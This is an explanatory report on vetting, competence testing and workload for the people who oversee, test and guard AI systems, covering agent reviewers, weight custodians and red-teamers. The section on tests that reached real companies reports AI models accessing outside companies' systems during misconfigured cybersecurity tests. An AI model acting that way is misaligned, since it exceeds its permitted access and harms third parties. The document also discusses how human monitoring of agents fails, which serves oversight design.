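If *b* is the share of staff who are bad actors, *s* the share of bad actors that vetting catches, and *f* the share of honest staff that it flags, then vetting flags (1 − *b*)*f* / (*bs*) honest people for each bad actor it catches. When *b* is very small, the company has more to gain from reducing false alarms than from catching a few more bad actors. For example, if one in 1,000 staff is a bad actor, vetting that catches 60% of bad actors and flags 5% of honest staff flags about 83 honest people for each bad actor caught. Raising detection to 90% with the same false alarm rate lowers that number to about 56, while cutting false alarms to 1% with detection still at 60% lowers it to about 17.

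This is a good reason to treat a flag as the start of an inquiry. Suppose investigators interview all 506 flagged people, clear 90% of the honest ones, and mistakenly clear one of the six bad actors. The company would then reject about 50 honest people and five bad actors, a ratio of ten to one. At 20 hours a case, the interviews would take over 10,000 hours, roughly a year's work for six investigators. If the company instead applied SEAD-4's rule on doubt to every flag without investigating further, it would reject all 500 honest people.

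The same numbers affect the argument over ICRAA. If all 506 flagged people could read their files, six bad actors would learn what the company knew about them, and 500 honest people would have a chance to correct mistakes. Lyons could reply that one warned spy may do more damage than 500 unfair rejections. That is plausible for a weight custodian but much less convincing for ordinary staff.

The figures are also a reason to concentrate deep vetting on a few posts. A foreign service is more likely to send its recruits to apply for the custodian role than for a job in accounts, so *b* is probably higher among custodian candidates. Vetting fewer candidates also means wrongly flagging fewer honest people. With 20 honest candidates and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the company would expect to flag one.

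### Exclusion on the same numbers

Class exclusion is also a test, one that flags every member of the class. The table compares vetting with the exclusion of a hypothetical class of 2,000 of the 10,000 staff, under three assumptions about how many of the ten bad actors belong to that class.

| Method | Bad actors stopped | Honest people flagged or excluded | Honest people per bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
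| Vetting | 6 | 500 | 83 |
| Exclusion, two bad actors in the class | 2 | 1,998 | 999 |
| Exclusion, four in the class | 4 | 1,996 | 499 |
| Exclusion, all ten in the class | 10 | 1,990 | 199 |

If the class contains two bad actors, excluding it works no better than excluding 2,000 people at random. If it contains four, as in the first section's example, its members are about twice as likely as the average employee to be bad actors, but exclusion still affects six times as many honest people per bad actor as vetting does. Exclusion would match vetting on this measure only if the class had about 340 people and still contained four of the ten bad actors.

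Vetting and exclusion should be compared by how much more often each picks out bad actors than honest people. In this example, vetting flags bad actors at 12 times the rate of honest people, while exclusion, with four bad actors in the class, picks them out at only twice the rate. Critics sometimes point out how many innocent people vetting flags, but this doesn't favor exclusion, because the rarity of bad actors raises the number of honest people affected by both methods.

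The last row contains the best case for exclusion. If every bad actor belonged to the class, exclusion would stop the four whom vetting misses, and a company might think that justified excluding 1,990 honest people if a single theft could be catastrophic. But it would need good evidence that the danger was so concentrated, which is hard to get when most bad actors go undetected. An excluded employee also has no second stage at which to show that the company is wrong. If the company interviews everyone in the class and lets some of them through, it is vetting them rather than excluding them.

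Vetting could perform much worse than in this example. If it caught only 10% of bad actors and still flagged 5% of honest people, it would flag about 500 honest people for the one bad actor it caught, which is no better than excluding a class that contains four bad actors. Poor checks on foreign records could bring its accuracy closer to that level. A company that cannot improve those checks may do better to reduce the role's access.

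### Polygraphs and personality tests

In 2003 the US National Research Council published a similar calculation about the polygraph in a review for the Department of Energy. The Department had begun testing employees after a spying scare at its nuclear weapons laboratories. The Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and made a fairly generous assumption about the test's accuracy. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 innocent employees would also fail, or about 200 for each spy caught. If they set it so that only 39 innocent employees failed, eight of the ten spies would pass.

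The Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees. Its defenders can still argue that people admit to things when they expect a test. Those admissions are useful because investigators can check them, whatever the machine shows. Under SEAD-4, officials may not act against someone solely because of an examiner's reading of the charts. Since 1988, federal law has barred most private employers from using the test on applicants.

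Screening for character is difficult because most existing personality tests are questionnaires, and a clever candidate can guess which answers the employer wants. In 2020 David Althaus and Tobias Baumann proposed developing tests that people could not fake, to detect malevolent traits such as psychopathy and sadism and keep people with those traits out of positions of great power. This is a reasonable research aim, since a person who enjoys cruelty should not control a powerful AI model.

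A personality test that nobody could fake would still flag mostly honest people. Suppose that ten of 10,000 staff are bad actors, that 2% of honest staff show the traits the test looks for, and that bad actors are five times as likely to show them. The test would find one of the ten bad actors and flag about 200 honest people. It would miss an engineer who steals because a government has threatened her parents, and probably one who steals out of political conviction, because neither needs an unusual personality.

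US disability law also restricts these tests. A test designed to reveal a mental disorder generally counts as a medical examination, which an employer may not require before making a conditional job offer.

An interviewer can learn more from a candidate's past conduct than from a psychopathy score. Former colleagues may remember whether the candidate took credit for other people's work, retaliated against someone who reported a mistake, or ignored inconvenient rules. Investigators can check these accounts with other witnesses, and the candidate can answer them more easily than a test score.

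## Competence, authority and independence of overseers and testers

Vetting may show that someone who reviews AI agents' actions is unlikely to betray the company, but not whether they would notice an agent about to delete a customer's data. A reviewer who notices also needs the authority to stop the agent and must be willing to use it when colleagues want the work finished.

### What European law requires of overseers

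The European Union's AI Act sets conditions for the people who oversee AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). The rules would cover a bank employee who oversees an AI system that ranks loan applicants, but probably not the imagined company's agent reviewer, who checks changes to internal code.

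Under Article 14, the provider, which is the company that develops a high-risk system, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that overseers be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
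- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, must choose overseers who are natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The words "natural persons" exclude all AI systems from the role, and each human candidate must meet the other requirements individually. If the deployer has reason to think that normal use of the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also suspend that use and inform the provider and the authorities.

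Article 26 does not specify a qualification, a number of training hours or a pass mark. At the bank, a competent overseer might need to know that the system misjudges self-employed applicants because most of its training data came from salaried people. She has no authority if she can only attach a comment to a refusal, and she lacks support if she has 400 refusals to review in a day, however good her training was.

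The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. As with two-person approval for model weights, the second check adds little if the second person goes along with the first. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to operate the system, which makes independent judgement less likely.

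The two-person rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in those fields could lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim, so the exception can remove the second check where a mistake would harm the person most.

### Later dates and a weaker literacy duty

None of these oversight duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.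 A private bank that installs a loan system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to appoint a competent overseer under the Act.

The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, on AI literacy (roughly, the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way). Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of literacy among their staff, according to the European Commission's *Article 4*. They now have to take measures to support the development of staff literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The Commission had proposed dropping the direct duty, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in this weaker form, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

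The Omnibus's change to Article 4 affects overseers less than it appears to. AESIA, Spain's AI agency, had already stated in published guidance that the old Article 4 did not require employers to measure what their staff knew. The Omnibus did not amend Article 26, so deployers of high-risk systems will still need competent overseers. It also added Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines, and these may clarify how employers can show that their overseers are competent.

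### Certificates and planted errors

Teams asked for proof of human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. A training certificate is somewhat better evidence, but it usually shows only that its holder could answer questions about oversight at the time of the course. Someone who can explain automation bias correctly in an exam may still approve a plausible mistake at work.

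A company can measure a candidate's performance directly with the test suggested earlier, in which it plants harmful steps in a simulated agent session. The candidate approves or stops each step without knowing which ones the company has planted. Stopping a harmful step counts as a hit, approving one counts as a miss, and stopping a harmless step counts as a false alarm.

When the company tests reviewers, it has to count false alarms as well as hits. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system found 71, but Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system that objected to every sentence would have scored 100. All seven errors that no system found were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test for reviewers of agents should include omissions,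 such as a session in which the agent skips making a backup and doesn't mention it.

Signal detection theory combines the two counts into two separate measures. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is "how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer", in the words of *Beyond Accuracy* (2026). The criterion, written *c*, is where the overseer draws the line between them. If *H* is the share of harmful steps that a reviewer stops and *F* the share of harmless ones, then

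*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A reviewer who guesses has a *d′* of 0. A reviewer with a positive *c* needs a lot of evidence before stopping anything, and one with a negative *c* stops things readily.

A perfect score would make *z* infinite. To avoid this, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of steps.

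### Ruth and Marek

Suppose two candidates for agent reviewer, Ruth and Marek, each judge 200 steps, of which 40 are harmful. The numbers are invented.

| | Ruth | Marek |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful steps stopped, out of 40 | 36 | 28 |
| Harmless steps stopped, out of 160 | 48 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 74% | 92% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.75 | 2.42 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.35 | 0.70 |

For Marek, the corrected shares are 28.5/41, or 0.695, and 4.5/161, or 0.028. Their *z* values are 0.51 and −1.91, which gives a *d′* of 2.42 and a *c* of 0.70.

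Marek is better than Ruth at telling harmful steps from harmless ones, but he waits for stronger evidence before he stops anything, so a company that looked only at the share of harmful steps stopped would choose Ruth. Instructions can often change how much evidence a person requires, but learning to tell the steps apart more accurately usually takes training or better tools. If Marek stayed as good at telling them apart and became strict enough to stop 90% of harmful steps, as Ruth does, he would stop about 13% of harmless ones, compared with her 30%. The company should probably hire Marek and tell him to be stricter.

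If Marek could not change, the choice between him and Ruth would depend on how much harm a missed step could do. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps a month, ten of them harmful. Ruth would stop nine of the ten and about 3,000 harmless steps, while Marek would stop seven and about 250. Ruth would therefore interrupt nearly 1,400 more harmless steps for each additional harmful step she stopped. That is too many if the worst step deletes a file that has a backup, but may be worthwhile if it could send the model's weights to a stranger.

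Accuracy alone would not show any of this. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that two ways of presenting AI assistance can produce the same accuracy while changing how much evidence people demand, and finds that expertise does not protect against this change. The test also needs enough planted errors, because with only 40, Marek's true hit rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 82%.

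### How often people catch AI's mistakes

The most relevant recent experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks despite a silent defect in the other two. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

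Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the solution was right at four or five out of five. They had been warned about the very weakness that misled them, so awareness of a system's limits, as Article 14 requires, is clearly not enough. An employer also learns little by asking candidates how confident they are.

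Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and skill levels were self-rated. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), organisations usually choose either subject experts or people trained to detect AI failures. For code review, these results favour subject experts, and long experience with AI tools should carry little weight.

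A recent failure also seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Results improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants saw their first-round scores. This suggests feedback helps, although practice may explain some of the improvement.

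*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports on a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and missed omissions about as often as factual errors.

Wrong advice can also lead people away from answers they would otherwise get right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which incorrect AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI advice.

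In an older experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the readers believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The product did not exist, and a real one might be wrong less often, so the figures do not predict error rates in hospitals. They do show that wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced readers, though less than inexperienced ones.

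An employer can reduce this bias by having people judge before they see the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares using AI as an adviser with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge independently and a second person decides when they disagree. If people and AI are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the procedure is right about 90% of the time. A person who sees the AI's advice and accepts 90% of it, whether or not it is correct, is still right only 80% of the time. But if the AI is right 95% of the time, the procedure is slightly less accurate than the AI alone. The procedure suits loan decisions better than reviewing an AI agent's work, because a person can assess a loan application from scratch but can't redo every step an agent takes.

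### When harmful steps are rare

In Ruth and Marek's test, one step in five was harmful. At work it might be one in 1,000, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that this share is well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. A reviewer's score on a test with many harmful steps therefore probably overstates the share of harmful steps they would stop on an ordinary day, even without fatigue.

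Rarity sometimes has the opposite effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes earlier studies in which people became more willing to report a target as targets grew rarer, depending partly on whether they got feedback on their accuracy after each judgement. Reviewers of AI agents seldom get such prompt feedback, so a company should measure the effect of rarity in its own setting instead of assuming it.

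Adding reviewers helps only under the right voting rule. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling judgements usually reduced misses, but not in a condition where 10% of items were targets and individuals already missed more than half of them. If three independent reviewers each miss 60% of harmful steps, a majority vote misses about 65%. Letting any one of them halt the agent reduces misses to about 22%, but any one reviewer's false alarm then halts it too.

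Planted errors can improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls on screens where a T appeared 10% of the time. They then added 50 trials, at least half of which contained a T, and told the students after each one whether a T had been present. The students found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary trials, with almost no increase in false alarms. In a second experiment with two different targets, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the added trials.

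Airports in many countries already work this way. Software projects images of guns or explosives into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags and immediately notifies the screener if they have caught one. Becker and colleagues note that screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

An AI company could plant dummy steps in its reviewers' live work, provided the software never carries out a dummy step that a reviewer approves. The benefit might be smaller than it is for finding a letter on a screen, because finding a flaw in code is much harder. The company would also have to keep changing the planted steps, or reviewers might learn to recognise last year's attacks without getting better at noticing new ones.

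### Who is qualified to test or audit

Testers and auditors need skills that reviewers may not have. A capability tester who cannot get dangerous answers out of a model may report that it cannot produce them, and the company may then release the model. The company can check a tester's skill by training a model to reveal a harmless secret only under unusual questioning, then seeing whether the tester finds it. It should also include models with no secret, to identify testers who exaggerate what they find.

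The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI relies mainly on credentials. Its indicative qualifications for people who evaluate models include a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience, and having designed a widely used evaluation method. These qualifications are reasonable evidence that someone understands the science. Companies that sign the code also agree to use qualified independent external evaluators, with exceptions, for example when a company searches for suitable evaluators and cannot find any.

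State legislators in Illinois (SB 315) and California (AB 1405) have also considered auditors' qualifications. The 2025 draft of the California bill would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing audits required by state law, and would have let people report an auditor's misconduct. A public register helps clients and officials avoid auditors with a bad record, but it cannot show whether a newly enrolled auditor is competent. The agency could test applicants' competence by having them audit a system with known faults.

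### Tests that reached real companies

In 2026, models made by Anthropic, Meta and Google reached real companies' systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. In Anthropic's case, described in the first section, the outside testing partner left internet access on against instructions. People who are good at measuring a model's hacking ability can still be bad at containing the model.

An instruction to disconnect the test machine may not have been followed, so the operator should try to reach an outside website from it before starting and call off the test if the page loads. The network should block every address that is not a permitted target, since a model operating as if it were in a simulation may target a real company. Someone should also confirm that the task is possible, since one of Anthropic's models entered a third party's system while working on an impossible task.

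The operator also has to watch the model's traffic during the test and be able to stop the test without first calling the client. The longest session in Anthropic's case lasted 34 hours. Watching a session that long takes several people, each of whom needs to know which connections are normal.

A doctorate or a published evaluation method is weak evidence that someone can recognize an unsafe test environment or halt a model quickly, but a practical exam can test both skills. The examiner gives the candidate several test environments, some with planted faults such as an open connection or a real password in a file, and asks which are safe to use. Then, during a run, the examiner makes the model contact a decoy server and times how long the candidate takes to halt the model. A company that hires an outside partner could ask the partner's staff to pass the same exam before giving them a model.

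### Overseers who gain from a release

A competence test measures what people can do when nothing depends on their answer. At work, stopping an agent may delay a product, annoy a manager or cost the reviewer a bonus. Such pressure may make reviewers more reluctant to act without making them any worse at recognizing problems.

Suppose Marek's bonus depends on his team releasing its product on time, and his criterion for stopping a step drifts from 0.70 to 1.2. He can still tell harmful steps from harmless ones as well as before, but he stops about 50% of the harmful ones instead of 70%. His false alarms fall to under 1%, so his manager sees fewer interruptions and may think he has improved. Errors planted in his live work might reveal the change, but a test in a quiet room would not, because his bonus would not depend on the result.

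Article 26 of the AI Act does not list independence among its requirements for overseers. A deployer could therefore comply with the article by appointing a competent sales manager to oversee a system whose sales determine the manager's pay. The Act does require the outside bodies that certify some high-risk products to be independent of the provider and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system.

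The imagined company can separate the two interests without hiring outsiders. Its agent reviewers could report to the head of security, who would set their pay without regard to release dates. A reviewer's decision to stop an agent would take effect immediately, and only a named executive could overrule it, with written reasons. This would give reviewers authority and make it harder for a product manager to wear them down in private.

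Outside auditors have a similar conflict of interest if the company they audit chooses and pays them. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract may demand more evidence before reporting a fault. Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office may appoint independent experts and auditors to help it monitor the AI systems it supervises. Auditors appointed by the regulator have less reason to please the company, though some may still hope to work for the industry later.

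Independent overseers tend to know less about a system, because the people who know it best usually helped to build it. An outsider who depends on the product team for every explanation is not very independent. One option is for an engineer from the team to explain the system and for someone who gains nothing from its release to make the decision.

Overseers can also be too quick to intervene. If the company blames its reviewers for every harmful step they miss but never for a needless delay, they will learn to stop almost everything, and product teams will look for ways around them. The company should therefore judge independent reviewers on false alarms as well as misses.

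## Demand, strain and fitness for the work

Marek may reliably stop an AI system's harmful steps in a one-hour test but miss them at the end of a long shift. A red-teamer may be very good at getting a model to produce abusive content and sleep badly because of the work. Whether people can keep doing a job depends partly on them and partly on the job's demands, which the employer can change.

### What the work asks of people

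An agent reviewer watches for hours for something that rarely happens, then may have seconds to decide whether to halt the agent. Agents can also work faster than people can check them, a problem that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls oversight saturation. Repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. They can approve this way for a long time before any harmful step gets through, so a clean safety record is weak evidence that they are still reading the requests.

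Red-teaming strains people differently from work that only involves viewing disturbing material, because the tester helps to create it. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this "interactional labor" in *When Testing AI Tests Us*. To find out whether a model would help a violent husband control his wife, for example, a tester has to write as the husband would, press the model when it refuses, read and record what it produces, and start again. Confidentiality agreements often forbid testers to discuss what they find, which makes it harder to explain a bad day to a friend. The work may also be getting worse because, according to *Locating Risk* (2025), people increasingly do the tasks that involve hate speech, trauma or simulated abuse as software takes over routine labelling.

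### Attention over a long watch

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, while urging them to pay attention had no effect. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Observers may lose sensitivity, adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a jump, or stop looking for a while.

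Studies of people at their real jobs are more reassuring. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed mammograms from about 1.07 million women, read by 360 experts in England. The experts found cancers at the same rate over 200 consecutive cases without a substantial break. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, which spared many healthy women a needless recall. In part of the data, two experts read the same cases in opposite orders, so easier cases coming later are unlikely to explain the results. A Norwegian study, however, found a small drop in cancers detected, about 5% over the first 100 cases.

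European rules require airport baggage screeners to take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, let 22 screeners at one airport continue for up to an hour, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. Over four months, both groups caught about 86% of the threats that software had projected into the images. In the longer sessions, detection fell over time only when bags came quickly. However, the screeners allowed up to an hour could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes.

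Buser and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez that found the same pattern. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, they caught 94% of projected threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. At slower rates, their performance was stable.

The English experts chose their own pace and breaks, which may be why they coped so well. A company can give the people reviewing its AI agent similar control by making the agent wait for approval before each risky step. If the agent keeps going until someone stops it, reviewers have to keep up with it, and long stretches of monitoring become more dangerous.

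### A rota for agent reviewers

Suppose the imagined company's agents take 25 risky steps a minute, eight hours a day, 20 days a month, and one step in 1,000 is harmful. Reviewers then have 240 harmful steps to catch among 240,000 each month. The steps are simple enough that a reviewer can judge several a minute.

The rota's miss rates come from Meuter and Lacherez. Above 5.4 steps a minute, a reviewer misses 6% of harmful steps at the start of a watch, rising steadily to 8% after 20 minutes and 13% after 30. The rate is kept at 13% beyond 30 minutes, which is a guess. At or below 5.4 steps a minute, the reviewer misses 6% throughout the watch. Ten minutes away from the screen restores full attention.

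| Reviewers on watch | Steps per reviewer per minute | Minutes on watch before a 10-minute break | Staff needed | Harmful steps missed per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.25 | 20 | 6 | 17 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 30 | 5.3 | 20 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 60 | 4.7 | 25 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 6 | 14 |

In the first row, the miss rate rises evenly from 6% to 8% during each watch. It averages 7%, so about 17 of the 240 harmful steps get through each month. Extending the watch to an hour saves a little over one post but lets about nine more through. If the miss rate kept climbing after 30 minutes instead of levelling off, about 34 would get through each month with hour-long watches.

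The first and last rows use the same six people. With five of them on watch, each reviewer handles fewer steps, and the team misses fewer harmful ones even though the watches are more than twice as long. On these assumptions, a lighter caseload prevents more misses than a shorter watch. The advantage is probably smaller in practice, because 5.4 was the median rate at one airport, not a known limit of human attention.

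Long watches also cause distress, which the table leaves out. In a simulation of baggage screening, *Why stop after 20 minutes?* found that breaks did not affect performance over an hour but did reduce distress. With a seventh reviewer, five people could watch for 25 minutes at a time and keep the lighter caseload.

Changing the rota cannot make up for reviewers' inability to recognise a problem. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people kept running tests and inspecting the output but still missed about 60% of silent defects. If harmful steps were that hard to spot, the team would miss about 145 of the 240 a month on any of these rotas. At the airport, differences between individual screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in threats caught as time on watch, caseload, date and time of day combined. The company should therefore make sure it selects and trains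 reviewers well before spending much effort adjusting their breaks.

### What is known about red-teamers' health

Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of how many red-teamers become ill from the work. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the work's psychological effects. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) still described the research as limited, including research on whether more severe material does more harm.

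Much of the direct evidence comes from interviews. Pendse and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which red-teamers described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and moral injury, which is guilt or shame about acting against one's own values. The better they were at the work, the worse they felt about themselves. But Anthropic surveyed its own red-teamers' wellbeing and found that they felt positive about their tasks. Neither result is strong evidence about red-teamers in general, because people who are suffering may be more willing to give an interview, and a company's survey can miss those who have already left.

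Pendse and colleagues base the rest of their case on comparisons with other work. US veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than those who had not, even after researchers accounted for how much violence they had seen. Some actors who played patients with depression began to have similar symptoms themselves. The closest comparison is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she was not real, but they reacted less strongly when she communicated only by text. This makes it plausible that abusing a machine upsets people, but brief distress in a laboratory is very different from a lasting illness.

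Researchers therefore often use evidence about content moderators, who decide whether online platforms should remove disturbing posts. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On questionnaires, 26% scored above the threshold for probable PTSD and 48% above that for probable depression.

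Gauthier and colleagues compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support. Five of the 19 moderators scored above the PTSD threshold on a questionnaire, but trained interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one. The interviewers found a current mood disorder in three moderators and in nobody from the comparison group. Gauthier and colleagues express this as a roughly eightfold risk, but that estimate is fragile because it depends on three people. The comparison group reported more alcohol problems than the moderators.

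Nobody had assessed the moderators before they took the job, so the study cannot show that moderation caused their symptoms. Daily hours of exposure did not reliably predict symptoms, but this is poor evidence that exposure is harmless, since most participants spent about four hours a day or less on distressing material, probably because employers limited it.

Moderators are also an imperfect proxy for red-teamers. A moderator may see photographs of a real child being abused, which is probably worse than reading a model's invented account. But the red-teamer had to think of a way to obtain that account, and may feel responsible for it. Rates among moderators could therefore overstate or understate the rates among red-teamers, and a company should not use them to predict how many of its testers will need care.

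### Excluding people thought vulnerable

A manager might try to protect staff by keeping certain groups away from the worst material. Red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) described a team in which managers gradually replaced men with women on tests involving pornography. One manager said the work could affect men's physical health. The change shifted the exposure to women without reducing the total. A US employer would have great difficulty defending this practice under Title VII.

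Excluding people with a history of mental illness would have removed at least 11 of Gauthier and colleagues' 19 US moderators, because 11 had experienced major depression at some time. Only three of the 19 had a current mood disorder, so at least eight of those excluded would not have had one. A questionnaire would also be a poor way to identify PTSD, because interviewers found that at least four of the five moderators who scored above the threshold did not have the disorder.

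The strongest predictor of symptoms was how often people had thoughts such as "I'm a loser". The study measured these thoughts in people already doing the job, where they could be a result of depression as well as a cause, so it gives little support for screening applicants for them. Under the direct-threat test, a US company would in any case have to make an individual assessment before excluding someone because of a disability.

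### The Human Reliability Program

The US Department of Energy assesses individuals much more fully for nuclear work. Its *Human Reliability Program* (2018) covers people whose jobs give them unescorted access to certain nuclear materials, explosive devices, facilities and programmes. They must meet "the highest standards of reliability and physical and mental suitability".

Under the rules reproduced by FindLaw, an employer must give the programme's doctor and psychologist an analysis of the job's tasks before they may assess a technician for a post that involves handling plutonium. Someone who lifts heavy containers needs different abilities from someone who watches instruments, so no single standard of health applies to everyone.

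A psychologist evaluates the candidate before her first certification. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical assessment*, a doctor considers whether she is a security concern and whether she has a condition that may prevent her from working reliably and safely. Her supervisor reviews her conduct, and managers evaluate her in a process that includes drug and alcohol tests. A security specialist then examines her personnel security file. The Code of Federal Regulations (2006) also required candidates to pass a counterintelligence evaluation that included a polygraph.

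The supervisory, medical and management reviews take place at least once every 12 months. If Carla's supervisor has a serious concern between reviews, he can remove her from these duties immediately. *Supervisory review*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, then requires him to ensure that she cannot enter the areas holding nuclear material, even with an escort, and to notify the responsible official within 24 hours. Officials can later reinstate her, keep her off the work until she completes treatment or another assessment, or recommend revoking her certification. The version of the regulations published by Chan Robles requires them to give written reasons if they reinstate her or recommend revocation.

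Temporary removal would suit the custodians of an AI company's model weights. If a custodian became severely ill or began behaving erratically, the company could suspend their access that day without having to decide whether they were dangerous. It could restore access after they recovered, and knowing this may make supervisors less reluctant to suspend someone.

However, the programme is intrusive. Under requirements reproduced by FindLaw, participants must sign releases and waivers and immediately report any physical or mental condition that requires medication or treatment. Taken literally, this includes taking antibiotics as well as being treated for depression.

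Such a duty may discourage people from getting help. Suppose 12 employees develop depression in a year, and nine would seek treatment if it were confidential. If they think they could lose their posts by reporting it, perhaps only four would. The company would then know about four of the 12, but eight would be working without treatment instead of three. These numbers are invented, but the company should expect some effect of this kind and weigh it against the benefit of knowing about the four.

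The programme is also a poor model for protecting red-teamers, because it assesses how reliable people are and what security risk they pose. A red-teamer who has nightmares may still be reliable and do excellent work. An AI company could reasonably use annual reviews and a limited reporting duty for the few people who can release a model's weights, within the limits that disability law sets on medical questions. It should offer most red-teamers confidential care and reduce the strain of their work.

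### Making the work easier to bear

Gauthier and colleagues recommend limiting moderators' daily exposure and giving them weeks or months on other work. They also suggest asking moderators to rate their distress during a shift and giving the results to them but not to their employer. Keeping the results from the employer is nearly the opposite of the nuclear programme's reporting duty. People are more likely to answer honestly if they cannot lose their job over the answer.

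*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that people who review AI agents' work move between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that they stay alert and keep their skills. A reviewer who checks code might spend one day a week writing it. The company can also check whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often as a shift goes on, which may be a sign of fatigue.

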